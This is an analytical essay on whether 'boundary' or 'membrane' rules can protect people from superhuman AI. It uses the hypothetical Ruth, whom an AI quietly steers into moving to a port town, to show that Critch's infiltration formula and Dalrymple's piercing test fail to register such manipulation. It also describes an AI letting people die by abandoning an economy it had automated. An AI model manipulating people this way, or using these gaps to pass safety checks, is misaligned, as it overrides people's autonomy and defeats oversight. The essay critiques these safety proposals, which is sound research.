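# Controlling a Person's Surroundings Without Crossing Their Boundary

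## What it means to steer someone from outside

Steering a person from outside means arranging their surroundings so that they predictably choose what the arranger wants, without tampering with their body or mind. Surroundings are everything a person meets that isn't part of them: the options open to them, prices, rewards, other people, places, and the order and timing in which these appear. Parents, shopkeepers, employers and town planners all do some of this. Philosophers and economists have long argued about it, mostly under other names such as education, paternalism or manipulation. It has also become a question in AI safety, because several researchers hope to protect people from very capable AI systems with a rule against crossing a person's boundary, and steering from outside doesn't cross that boundary.

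### Why a boundary looks like a good rule

A boundary, in this sense, is whatever separates the inside of a person (body, mind, decisions) from the rest of the world. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives examples ranging from a cell membrane and a person's skin to a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. He means a layer that an observer can find in the world without relying on the living thing's own account of where it lies, not just any social norm, and he has since given the idea a mathematical form. Some writers prefer the word "membrane" for the same thing. *Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) compares the protection a membrane gives with that of physical distance. Someone who lives a thousand miles from everybody else is hard to shoot, and a bacterium surrounded by enemies gets similar protection by controlling what comes in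 and what goes out.

A crossing is an influence that reaches the inside of a person without going through their ordinary senses and without their consent. The definition includes consent because otherwise it would count surgery to remove a tumour as a crossing, even when the patient had agreed to it.

The rule is attractive because it appears to avoid the need to define what is good for people. Somebody who builds a mind far more capable than any human and instructs it to do what is good for people must first settle what that is, then write it down without mistakes, since the machine will pursue the mistakes just as competently. In a second post, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), Lakin points out that one can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, with no theory of what the bacterium prefers.

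David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, makes a related case in a comment reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), where he calls defending the boundaries of sentient beings "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'". He hopes to check an AI system's plans against a rule protecting those boundaries before anyone carries out the plans. By early 2024 he had about £50 million from the British government for a programme that draws on the idea. In an exchange with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says he wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy. Steering from outside causes trouble for the second injunction, since one can arguably disrespect a person's autonomy from a distance.

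Similarly, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) suggests a superhuman AI whose only job is to keep the peace between states. It is modeled on the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people against violence and theft and otherwise leaves them alone. A commenter on the post worried about propaganda, because telling legitimate influence from illegitimate influence seems much harder than determining whether one country has invaded another.

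### Four ways of affecting a person

Lakin doesn't present the boundary rule as covering all of safety, and asks in the second post which violations of a person's safety don't cross their boundary. A reader replied with a list of test cases, and Dalrymple answered them one by one.

| What someone does to you | Is it a crossing? |
| --- | --- |
| Speaks, and so distracts you | Probably not |
| Destroys all your food sources without touching you | Almost surely not |
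| Has a cure for your fatal illness and keeps it | Definitely not |
| Encloses your house in concrete while you are inside | Probably |
| Gives you, free, food you would have bought anyway | Probably not |
| Offers a bad trade, knowing an advert you just saw will make you accept | Definitely not |
| Shows you the advert | Maybe |

These answers make most sense as a sorting of four different kinds of influence.

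One way to steer someone from outside is to cross their boundary, most plainly by drugging them or rewiring their brain. Dalrymple would also count a sound violent enough to do damage. He includes blocking someone's way with concrete, even though nobody touches them. He reasons that people can normally walk from one street to the next, and any sensible model of a human being includes that ability, so removing it breaks the model. If the person is already in effect a prisoner, he adds, more concrete changes nothing. On his account, then, a crude enough rearrangement of someone's surroundings is a crossing, and the difficult cases are rearrangements that leave the person able to walk about as usual.

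Persuasion through speech is different because it reaches a person through the senses, as information is supposed to. Dalrymple calls advertising a weak point of the boundary concept and thinks superhuman persuasion needs a further rule, perhaps one that forbids autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

Another way to act on a person from outside is to withhold necessities, for example by burning their crops or keeping a cure from them. Dalrymple concedes that a boundary rule does not help here, and proposes adding a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and breathable air. A commenter on the 2023 compilation describes how, without such goals, an AI could let everyone die without crossing anyone's boundary. It could automate the whole economy, wait until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it.

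The remaining method is to arrange what a person encounters, which is the subject here. The free food is a friendly example and the bad trade an unfriendly one. Dalrymple accepts the food on the condition that the person keeps the usual amount of control over whether to take it. He has no doubts about the trade, because he holds that exploiting a tendency somebody already has, and that nobody has corrupted, is not a boundary violation. Neither of his two additions would rule out the trade. The person who accepts it may be well fed, and a ban on communication would not cover a price or a vacant flat, since neither is a message.

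The lines between persuading someone, depriving them and controlling their surroundings are not sharp. An advert is both speech and part of the surroundings, and there is no exact point at which a rise in the price of bread becomes deprivation. But in many cases a person has everything they need and nobody argues with them, yet someone else has decided what they will come across.

### The cafeteria

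*Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) describes a mild form of steering, using the example of a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. She could choose the order she thinks will leave customers best off, choose at random, or maliciously try to make them as fat as possible. She can't avoid choosing an order, because the food has to go somewhere. She also coerces nobody, since a customer who wants cake can walk past the fruit and take it. Thaler and Sunstein would even accept moving the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners have to get up a second time, as long as the desserts are easy to find and nobody forbids them.

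The director controls what is generally called choice architecture, the way options are presented to the person choosing. It includes which options exist, their order, how much effort each takes, and the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing. According to UChicago News, Thaler applies the term to menus, shop layouts and other environments that people design. A nudge is one kind of change in choice architecture. *What Is a Nudge?* quotes Thaler and Sunstein's definition, under which a nudge alters behaviour predictably, forbids no option, leaves economic incentives much as they were, and takes little money or effort to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it removes an option. Doubling the price of cake would change what people eat, but it isn't a nudge either, because it changes their economic incentives.

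In their later book, the cafeteria belongs to a school district and its manager is named Carolyn. The passage, which appears in Thrive Global's *The Cafeteria*, presents her as honest but notes that a corrupt manager could exploit their power through the order of the food, and the technique would work equally well for either manager.

Steering someone from outside includes nudges, but also real changes in prices and rewards, and even in who lives next door. It can extend beyond a single choice, such as what to eat for one lunch.

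### Rousseau's tutor

The extreme version of steering someone from outside is older than the economics. In Book II of *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau recommends a way to bring up a boy without giving him orders.

Rousseau complains that the authority of ordinary schoolmasters is visible. The child knows who is giving the commands, so he studies that person for weak spots and bargains an hour's work for a week of indulgence. Rousseau's tutor gives the child nobody to bargain with. He controls the boy's work, play, pleasures and pains by controlling everything around him, and he lets the boy believe that he is his own master. "There is no subjection so complete as that which preserves the forms of freedom," Rousseau writes. The boy does only what he wants, but the tutor has shaped what he wants and ideally foresees every step he takes. Since nothing thwarts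 the boy, he has nothing to hide, so the tutor can more easily observe him and arrange his surroundings.

Rousseau gives an example from a few weeks he says he spent in charge of a spoilt child. The boy announced that he would go out alone, expecting somebody to stop him. Rousseau, who had prepared the outing with the father's agreement, wished him a pleasant journey. The boy's footman had instructions not to go with him. In the street the boy heard neighbours remark on the naughty child who had no one to look after him, and other boys made fun of his fine clothes. A friend of Rousseau's whom the boy had never met followed at a distance, started talking to him at the right moment, and within half an hour brought him home ashamed. The boy never threatened to go out alone again. Rousseau is pleased that he achieved this without commanding or forbidding anything.

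Two easy objections to this have little to do with surroundings. First, Rousseau deceives the boy by pretending to be busy, and his friend acts a part. Second, the pupil is a child, whom somebody has to bring up one way or another. A cleaner test would involve an adult and no deception.

### Ruth

Ruth is thirty-six, keeps the books for a building firm, and has been meaning for years to retrain as a nurse. An AI system much more capable than any human aims to get her to move to a port town four hours away and work for a shipping company instead. The system never touches her, threatens her or lies to her. It predicts what she will do from the kinds of things people around her could observe.

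The system selects what appears in Ruth's feed, including the waiting lists at nursing schools and an interview with a woman who is glad she left an inland town for the coast. Every item is true. The system also decides what the shops near her stock and what they charge. When the flat next door falls vacant, it gets the listing to a retired harbour pilot who is looking to move. He takes the flat for his own reasons, knows nothing of any plan, and likes to talk about ships. Ruth receives a genuine job offer from a shipping company on the evening of a bad day at work. A change in the train timetable puts her on the same platform as an old friend, who now lives in the port town and invites her to visit.

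Ruth could refuse any of this. She has enough money and food, and a nursing school would treat her fairly if she applied. After two years she moves to the coast. If her sister asks why, Ruth can give good reasons, each based on something that really happened. She doesn't know that anything was arranged. The same methods could have led her into nursing if the goal had been different.

It matters that the arranger is so much more capable than Ruth. *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009), an essay on what it would be like to receive help from a superhuman mind, says the closest human parallel is the relation of parent to child. Even that isn't very close, because parents can't predict the future or manage their children in fine detail. Rousseau's tutor, who foresees every step, is an ideal that Ruth's system comes near to meeting.

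Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose target is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it hands you $250 and leaves. On one way of counting, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. But your efforts made no difference to whether you ended up with a million, because if you had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole amount. Suppose a second AI gives everyone a flat million and then leaves. Every dollar you earn now adds to your total, so this AI has steered you less, even though it has given you far more. Yudkowsky also raises the objection that a person who minds this difference cares about how the helper reached its decision, not only about what it did. He thinks people are entitled to care about that, because they can want to really steer their own lives and not merely to believe that they do.

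Ruth is in the position of the person with the $250. If she had turned down the shipping company, the system would have arranged another offer, perhaps a better one. If she had disliked the harbour pilot, it would have found another way for the coast to come up in conversation. Her refusals are real, but the system uses each one to decide what to try next. The cafeteria director, by contrast, puts out the fruit and does nothing further if someone ignores it and takes cake.

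There are three main positions on whether anyone has wronged Ruth. The first is that only crossing a person's boundary wrongs them, so Ruth has no complaint, because nobody has interfered with her body or mind. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) defends the second, that some arrangement of people's choices is often unavoidable, and that steering people towards their own welfare respects their freedom as long as they can still choose otherwise. The third is that Ruth is unfree because something else has the power to rearrange her options at will, a condition political philosophers call domination. On this view, she would be unfree even if it never used that power.

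## How a boundary is defined formally, and why this steering does not register

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (October 2022) defines a boundary mathematically. Under this definition, nothing that happened to Ruth on her way to the coast crossed her boundary. That result follows from the position of one symbol in one formula and doesn't depend on any fine judgement about her case.

### Dividing the world into four

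Critch describes the world as a series of complete states, one for each tick of a clock, where each state depends only on the one before it. "Complete" means that a state includes every detail of everything. He then divides each state into four parts:

- V, the inside of the living thing, which he calls its viscera. For a person this includes thoughts as well as organs.
- A, the active boundary, meaning those features of the boundary that the inside mostly controls. These are the person's actions.
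- P, the passive boundary, meaning those features of the boundary that the environment mostly controls. These are the person's perceptions.
- E, the environment, which is everything else.

The four parts cover the whole world without overlapping, though they needn't correspond to separate regions of space.

A boundary exists where certain direct influences are missing from one tick to the next. The environment can change what Ruth perceives, and her perceptions can change what she thinks and does, but the environment has no direct effect on her thoughts or actions. Her thoughts can change her actions, and her actions can change the environment, but her thoughts have no direct effect on the environment or on what she perceives next. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), which explains Critch's idea in plain language, gives the example of light shining in someone's eyes, which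 then send a signal to the brain.

Statisticians call such a layer a Markov blanket, meaning a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because it has one channel inward and another outward, and approximate because no real boundary is perfect. For example, airborne viruses get in and faint traces of brain activity leak out. To call the whole thing alive, he also requires that the inside and the boundary together make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

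### Infiltration

Since real boundaries leak, Critch measures how much gets through. The unit here is the bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits that learning one of them tells you about the other. Conditional mutual information is how much it still tells you when you already know some third thing. Critch defines infiltration as

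> Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

An observer who knows all of Ruth's thoughts, actions and perceptions at this moment could try to predict her thoughts and actions one tick later. The expression after "Mut" gives the number of extra bits the observer would gain by also knowing the state of the rest of the world. "Agg" combines the values for every moment into one number. Critch leaves open whether to use an average, a discounted average or the largest value. The choice matters because one afternoon of tampering with someone's brain would barely change a plain average over a lifetime but would still show up in the largest value. The symbol φ is a probability distribution over the histories the world might have.

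Exfiltration is the mirror image, and roughly corresponds to mind-reading. Suppose someone knows Ruth's current actions, perceptions and surroundings, and is predicting her future perceptions and surroundings. Exfiltration is the number of extra bits of information they would get from also knowing her thoughts.

The vertical bar in the formula means "given that you already know", and P comes after it, so the observer already knows everything that reached Ruth through her eyes and ears. Suppose her next thoughts and actions depend only on her present thoughts, actions and perceptions, plus chance unrelated to the outside world. Then infiltration is zero whatever produced those perceptions, whether it was the weather or a feed that somebody spent a year arranging.

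P would be hard to remove from that position, because if the observer didn't already know Ruth's perceptions, every glance at a train timetable would count as infiltration. The timetable comes from outside and affects what she does next.

The definition also misses steering from outside for a deeper reason, which is that describing such steering requires mentioning what the arranger wants, and Critch tries to define boundaries without relying on anyone's wants. He suspects that living things with very different preferences would still tend to converge on respecting boundaries, because concepts such as mutual information mean the same to all of them. He calls this speculation, but he thinks there is a theorem to find.

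Critch's informal aims seem to go further than the formula. In a later post, which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes, he writes that an AI system should not diminish people's autonomy to decide whether to correct it by "messing with the human's perceptions, actions, or viscera (thoughts)". That list includes perceptions, but the formula counts as infiltration only the effects on actions and viscera that perceptions don't already account for.

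Scott Garrabrant, whose mathematical work on agents resembles Critch's, praised *«Boundaries», Part 3a* but doubted that the boundary splits cleanly into active and passive parts. He expected both sides to control some parts of the boundary and neither side to control others. Critch answered that the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, could show which side controls each feature more.

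Ruth and her environment share control over what she reads, since it depends on both where she looks and what is there. Suppose the environment normally has 60% of the control, and the system's efforts raise that to 99%. Under Critch's proposal, what she reads belongs to P both before and after the change, because the method sorts each feature by which side has more control, regardless of the margin.

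### The decision rule

Critch also models how the person responds to their perceptions, using a decision rule that takes their present inside, actions and perceptions and gives probabilities for their next inside and actions. The rule leaves out the environment, so it can describe a person perfectly only if infiltration is zero. He measures the mismatch between the rule and reality with a "description error", which can be any quantity that equals zero exactly when the two agree. One of the two he suggests is the KL divergence, which measures how surprising reality would be to somebody who relied on the rule.

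He warns that a low description error doesn't mean the person decides well. If a gambler always chases his losses, a rule that predicts this describes him perfectly, even though he is deciding badly.

Anyone who steers a person from outside relies on the person's decision rule. The system that moved Ruth predicted that she would look more kindly on a job offer after a bad day, and its plan works only if her rule stays the same. Drugging her might change the rule, but timing the offer well leaves it unchanged.

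Critch's treatment of consent also relies on the decision rule. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchanging DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up, then Bailey's boundary is crossed but not violated. Dalrymple, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, says that a full theory of such agreed crossings would be better than what he has now, but that he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. As the test stands, an arranger could pass it by setting up Bailey's surroundings so that Bailey's own rule leads it to open up.

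A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raised a similar problem. Cells generally let viruses in, so the reader asked how to distinguish a virus from a nutrient without mentioning the cell's preferences. Critch's definition allows an answer. Once inside, a virus takes over the cell, and the cell's old decision rule no longer describes what the cell does. A nutrient leaves the rule intact. But a vacancy at a shipping company also leaves Ruth's rule intact, so by this test the job offer counts as a nutrient.

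### An example with numbers

Suppose Ruth is choosing between two evening classes she likes equally, and she takes whichever is listed first with probability 0.8 (an invented figure). The system decides the order and is steering her toward one of the classes, its target. An outside observer doesn't know which class is the target and considers each equally likely.

If a coin toss decided the order, Ruth would take the target half the time. The system always lists the target first, so she takes it 80% of the time.

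To work out the infiltration, start with an observer who can see the list. This observer gives the first class a probability of 0.8. Now tell the observer what the system wants. The probability is still 0.8, because Ruth responds to the order in the same way whether a system or a coin produced it. The extra knowledge was worth nothing, so infiltration is zero. (This assumes that whatever makes her take the second class one time in five is inside her or pure chance.)

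The system's aim does reach her choice, though. An observer who can't see the list and doesn't know the aim is completely unsure which class she will take, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the observer learns the aim, the uncertainty falls to that of an 80–20 gamble:

> −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

The difference, about 0.28 bits, is how much of the system's aim passes into each choice.

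In a real crossing, by contrast, a transmitter acts directly on Ruth's brain. A coin toss sets the order of the list, but she takes the target 80% of the time whatever the order. Learning the aim then helps an observer who can see the list to predict her choice, because they can no longer predict it from the list alone.

| What happens | She takes the target | Aim passed into her choice | Infiltration |
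| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coin toss sets the order | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The system sets the order | 80% | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| A coin toss sets the order and a transmitter acts on her brain | 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |

In the last two rows, the system is equally successful and passes on the same amount of information. Infiltration differs between them because it depends on the route the influence took.

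The system in Ruth's story also reacted to her refusals. Suppose that whenever she picks the other class, the system finds an honest reason to offer the choice again, such as a change of timetable. It offers the choice up to three times and stops as soon as she picks the target. Assume that the offers are independent, so her chance of taking the first-listed class stays at 0.8 each time. She avoids the target only if she turns it down all three times, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The system therefore succeeds 99.2% of the time, and the final outcome carries about 0.93 bits of information about the system's aim, out of a possible 1 bit, while infiltration is still zero.

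Much of that success comes from asking again and stopping at the right moment. If a coin toss set the order in each of the same three presentations, Ruth would still end up in the target class 87.5% of the time.

The independence assumption favors the system, since people remember what they have already turned down. If her preference for the first-listed class fell from 0.8 to 0.6 the second time and to 0.5 the third, the system would succeed 96% of the time. If she became annoyed and started refusing on principle, it could succeed much less often. But her memory of earlier rounds is part of V, which also comes after the bar, so infiltration would be zero in all these cases.

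Measuring exfiltration doesn't detect the steering either, because the system needs only a record of Ruth's past choices, and choices are actions that anyone nearby can see. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* notes that people who thought somebody could predict them well, and didn't want this, would probably take evasive action, but Ruth doesn't know there is anything to evade.

In the discussion under that post, a commenter argues that being certain an attacker can reach you only through your normal inputs "doesn't help very much". The commenter suggests that a mind live inside a sealed computation, with no input, until it has grown up enough to cope. If the environment is superintelligent and doesn't filter the mind's input to make it safe, the commenter thinks going blind for a very long time might be the only responsible course. Ruth can't follow this advice because she can't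 run on a computer, and she needs input from her surroundings to go to work.

The formula can also miss real crossings, because mutual information is zero when one of the variables never changes. If the transmitter pushes Ruth towards the same class in every history that φ covers, learning the aim tells the observer nothing, and infiltration from the transmitter is zero. When people ask whether someone interfered with Ruth, they usually want to know what she would have done with the transmitter off, which is a question about causes.

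### Dalrymple's version

David Dalrymple uses Critch's mathematics but frames the question in causal terms. In a January 2024 comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he explains that a boundary divides a model, not physical space. The model is a cause-and-effect diagram that simplifies a far more detailed picture of the physical world. In this diagram, the outside affects the inside only through the ordinary channels.

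He defines piercing a boundary as causing this simplified model to predict worse. He measures the loss against the best model that has the same parts but may include any arrows across the boundary. So you have pierced the boundary if a forbidden arrow would improve the predictions, but would not have done so without your action.

In the evening class example, the simplified model includes Ruth's habit of taking the first-listed class 80% of the time. Adding an arrow from the system's aim to her choice wouldn't improve the model, so setting the order of the list doesn't pierce her boundary. The transmitter pierces it because her choices stop following the list. This holds even if the transmitter always pushes her the same way, so Dalrymple's version avoids the problem with φ.

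Dalrymple's version also covers some changes to a person's surroundings that Critch's formula leaves out. If somebody encloses Ruth's house in concrete while she is inside, infiltration under Critch's formula is zero, at least until she begins to starve, since she can see and feel the walls. Dalrymple's version registers the concrete because the simplified model predicts that she can walk to the next street, and now she can't.

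The comment also permits a gift of food, provided that Ruth has the usual control over whether to accept it and the gift falls within the model's "operating conditions", the range of circumstances the model was built to describe. These conditions apply to each gift separately, so they don't restrict the giver's motives or the combined effect of a long series of gifts. Everything Ruth received before she moved would have met them.

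Dalrymple's definition also has trouble ruling out the bad trade. The trader can count on the sale because Ruth has a tendency that the trader exploits. If the model already includes that tendency, it also predicts that Ruth will accept, so its prediction error stays low.

His answer assumes that nobody has corrupted the tendency, but it's less clear what counts as corruption. On the most natural reading, a tendency is corrupted only if someone produced it by piercing the boundary, so one acquired through years of ordinary experience isn't corrupted, even if someone arranged the experience. Rousseau's tutor could spend a boy's childhood forming his habits and then exploit them, and neither step would count as crossing the boundary.

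He judges the advert by whether the simplified model, built on typical dealings between people, describes its effect on her decisions well. An ordinary advert passes this test, but an unprecedented "superstimulus" that affects people far more strongly than anything they normally meet does not. He isn't satisfied with the test because he thinks the existing patterns in advertising are "already pretty bad".

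The difficulty is that typical dealings set the standard, and people already steer one another a good deal. He also doesn't specify whose dealings count as typical, or from what period. If AI systems spent twenty years arranging what people came across, a model fitted to those years would treat the arranging as normal. He identifies advertising as the weak point of the boundary concept, but the trade raises the same problem without requiring any message from the trader beyond the offer.

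### Extending the boundary outwards

One might try to solve this by drawing the boundary further out to include some of Ruth's surroundings. A reply in the same discussion suggests that membranes might include property rights, in which case destroying someone's food could count as a violation. The person who had asked about the food pointed out that it belongs to a farmer. Ruth's case has the same difficulty, because she doesn't own the flat next door or the train timetable.

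Another commenter argues more generally that any definition of a boundary either leaves several easy ways to hurt someone without piercing it, or covers so much that people's boundaries overlap and everyone pierces everyone else's all the time. In the second case, talking about membranes amounts to talking about implied consent. Someone fairly objected that the commenter had not shown that every possible definition has one of these problems. But the overlap is easy to find in Ruth's case, because the retired harbour pilot's choice of a flat is both part of her surroundings and his own decision about where to live.

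Researchers have raised other technical problems with the definition. Living things move, so the variables that make up their boundaries keep changing. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected to Markov blankets on similar grounds, as *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* reports, though he later withdrew the objection. Critch's definition also assumes a single clock for the whole world, which Dalrymple calls inadequate in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. Solving these problems would help an AI system locate Ruth's boundary, but it wouldn't change the score for arranging the world around her.

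### The situation rule

The situation rule, the counterpart of the decision rule, is the part of Critch's definition most relevant to a person's surroundings. It describes how the world responds to what the person does. It takes the person's actions and perceptions and the state of the environment, and gives probabilities for what the person will perceive next and what state the environment will be in. The rule is accurate when exfiltration is zero, meaning that the world responds to the person's actions and not directly to their thoughts.

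Critch says the rule can keep working only if the environment does not damage the rule's validity too badly. He calls such an environment "sufficiently hospitable" and suggests that this could define having a niche, an idea he had earlier applied to jobs and work-life balance. To survive, a living thing needs both the rule that describes how it responds to the world and the rule that describes how the world responds to it to keep holding.

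This requires only that the world's responses stay regular and leave the person alive. A famine or house fire that killed the person would not meet these requirements, but many different patterns of response would.

Ruth's town could exist in two versions. In the first, she turns down the shipping company's offer and it lapses. In the second, she turns it down, a better offer arrives the following week, and the next person to move in next door also loves the sea. Each town has its own situation rule. Someone who could read the second town's whole rule would see the steering in it, as statements about what happens when Ruth refuses. Nothing in either town has direct access to her thoughts, and she can live in both, so both are hospitable in Critch's sense.

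The second town may even be more hospitable than the first, where Ruth's health and finances would be left to chance. A system steering her toward a desk by the sea in two years' time has a reason to keep her healthy and solvent until then, and to keep the building firm from going bankrupt at a time that would disrupt the plan.

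## The view that only crossings count, and the case of the surrounded person

One response to an infiltration score of zero is to accept it. On this view, Critch's formula leaves out nothing that matters, because the system that moved Ruth to the coast never touched her or took anything that belonged to her, and so did not wrong her. People who hold this view may still dislike the system and refuse to build one.

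### Means and context

The most careful basis for this view comes from Arthur Ripstein, whose *Force and Freedom* (2009) reconstructs Immanuel Kant's political philosophy. Kant held that every human being has one inborn right, which is to be independent of constraint by other people's choices, as far as everyone else can have the same independence. Ripstein determines which effects of other people's choices amount to constraint by looking at a person's means, which are their body and whatever they own. On his account, you are free as long as you are the one who decides which ends to pursue with your means. Wright (2022) sets out this account in detail before attacking it in *Kantian Freedom as “Purposiveness”*.

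Ripstein thinks there are only two ways to violate this freedom. Someone can damage your means or stop you from using them, for example by breaking a pianist's fingers or handcuffing her. Or someone can use your means for a purpose you haven't chosen. Ripstein imagines a dentist who secretly fluoridates the teeth of a campaigner against fluoride. The campaigner may well end up with better teeth, but the dentist has still done wrong, because the decision wasn't the dentist's to make.

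Anything else people do merely changes the context in which you act. Somebody buys the last quart of milk before you reach the shop, or makes plans with the friend you had hoped to see. A competitor opens next door and takes your customers. Zanitelli (2022), in *Freedom as Non-Domination and Private Law's Autonomy*, quotes another of Ripstein's examples. You grow mushrooms in the shade of your neighbour's dilapidated garage, the neighbour pulls it down, and the sun kills the mushrooms. This harms you but doesn't wrong you, because your right to the mushrooms forbids others from carelessly spilling fungicide on them but doesn't oblige your neighbour to keep providing shade.

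Ruth's move to the coast consisted of events like these. A shop changed its stock, a flat went to one tenant and not another, and a company offered her a job. The view requires that whoever did each of these things was entitled to do it. If the system changed the train timetable by breaking into the railway's computers, it wronged the railway, but not Ruth, who never had a right to a particular train.

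Kant's theory of law has no place for the obvious complaint on Ruth's behalf, that all this served a purpose that wasn't hers. Zanitelli cites Kant's remark that law takes no account of the end each person has in mind. So a man who opens a rival shop out of spite is in the same legal position as one who needs the income.

### A line around each person

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) reaches a similar conclusion with a different picture, in which a line around each individual encloses an area in "moral space". On the Lockean view he favours, the person's natural rights determine where the line runs. He calls rights "side constraints", meaning that they limit how anyone may pursue a goal and aren't themselves goals to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example that you may not kill one innocent person even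 if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three. Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives, so no larger being benefits when one person loses and others gain. As long as you stay outside other people's lines, you may do what you like, which seems to include rearranging the world around Ruth.

Nozick wavers over how strong the line is. In one chapter he allows some crossings without consent, provided that whoever crosses pays the other person enough compensation to leave them no worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if rights only protect people against net losses, they don't forbid meddling that leaves people better off, which Nozick wanted to forbid. To rule out the dentist, the line has to protect people's choices even when those choices are bad for them. But then the view rests on the importance of people deciding for themselves, and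 it's less obvious that an arranger who never crosses the line leaves them able to do so.

Nozick's guess about why people have such rights makes this more awkward. He suspects the reason has to do with the meaning of life, because people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan. He imagines someone who forgets each day overnight but happens to pick up every morning where they left off, so that their life follows a pattern a person with a memory might have chosen. Nozick says this person still isn't leading the same sort of life as someone who chose that pattern. Ruth has a good memory and chose every step herself, but her life also follows a coherent plan that she didn't make. If people have these rights because they give their lives meaning by shaping them, the same reason seems to apply to control that crosses no boundary.

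A defender could answer that side constraints leave Ruth free to make plans and were never meant to guarantee that her plans prevail over everyone else's. That's fair, although the system, unlike everyone else, has a plan for her.

### A minimum that an observer can check

People who want to use boundaries in AI safety claim less than Nozick does, since they don't expect the rule to cover all of safety. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple aims to prevent harm, protect autonomy and, more ambitiously, keep humans from being shut out of cooperation. He borrows these three aims from the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who divides ethics into concern, respect and cooperation.

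On this account the boundary rule sets a minimum. Conduct can satisfy the rule and still be bad, and then other rules or other people's disapproval must deal with it. Nozick came to a similar position late in life, writing that respect for negative rights is the first of several layers of ethics and the only one that a society may force on its members.

As with Lakin's bacterium, an observer doesn't need to know Ruth's preferences, such as whether she would rather be a nurse, to tell whether anyone has cut her skin or drugged her. To tell whether someone has steered her, the observer would need to know what would otherwise have happened, and probably what she and the arranger each wanted. A rule that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences may also be easier for rivals to accept. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* argues that the United States and China could both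 agree to an AI that stops invasions, partly because the AI wouldn't decide how to divide up the future.

However, that proposal already goes beyond crossings. Neyman also wants the night watchman to prevent underhanded bargaining, such as a government getting Muslim countries to sign a deal by threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad, which wouldn't invade anybody. One commenter adds that if war is no longer available as a last resort, what replaces it matters a great deal, because whatever each side can fall back on shapes the negotiations. Likewise, if no individual could use force against another, control over other people's surroundings would be worth more than it is now.

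### Everyone changes everyone's surroundings

The main argument for counting only crossings is that people can't avoid changing one another's surroundings. Ripstein says that nobody can be independent of the effects of other people's choices unless those people become less free.

If two shoppers want the last quart of milk, and each has a right that nobody remove an option they were about to take, then each has a duty to leave the milk on the shelf, and it goes to waste. In Ruth's case, such a right would prevent the harbour pilot from taking the flat next door and her old friend from moving to the port. Ruth would violate it herself every day, because nobody else can have her bookkeeping job at the building firm while she holds it.

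This seems decisive against a right to undisturbed surroundings. But Ruth's complaint could rest on a narrower right, that nobody arrange her surroundings to produce a choice they have picked for her. Under that right, both shoppers may buy milk and the pilot may live where he likes. It would still rule out a lot of ordinary behavior, such as shopkeepers putting chocolate beside the till and recruiters ringing on Friday afternoons. One could narrow it again to cover only arrangers who keep adjusting a person's surroundings until they get the result they want, as Ruth's system did.

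A Kantian would object that any such right makes an act lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Suppose two landlords let similar flats on the same terms to two retired sailors, and one landlord hopes that his tenant will talk to Ruth about ships. Under such a right, only that landlord would have done wrong, though an onlooker would see no difference. This is a disadvantage, but perhaps not a decisive one, since criminal courts routinely inquire into people's purposes. The argument about the milk therefore rules out one possible right but doesn't show that no right could cover Ruth's case.

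### The surrounded person

Nozick described a difficulty for his own theory in a footnote. Suppose that all land is private, including the roads, and that a rich enemy buys everything around someone's plot. The plot's owner has done nothing to deserve punishment, but he can't leave without trespassing. The enemy has crossed no boundary, because he bought each field from a willing seller. If the trapped man stepped off his own land, he would be the first to cross one.

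Dalrymple's answer about concrete doesn't settle this, since nobody has built anything and only property rules keep the man in. If a person's boundary ended at their skin, walking across a field would cross nobody's boundary, and the enemy could shut the man in only by having somebody physically stop him. The trap depends on treating land as inside its owner's boundary, so an AI system whose boundaries included property rights would have Nozick's problem too.

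One reply is that the man should have bought a right of way along with his land. *Must Right-Libertarians Embrace Easements by Necessity?* (Dominiak 2019) attributes roughly this view to the economist Walter Block and the legal theorist Stephan Kinsella, both libertarians. Block expects careful buyers to take out "access insurance", and says that those who don't have only themselves to blame. Nozick had anticipated this reply and asked, "exit to where?" A right of way over the neighbouring field ends at its far side, and the enemy may own the next field too. However far the man's rights of way extend, the enemy can buy land further out.

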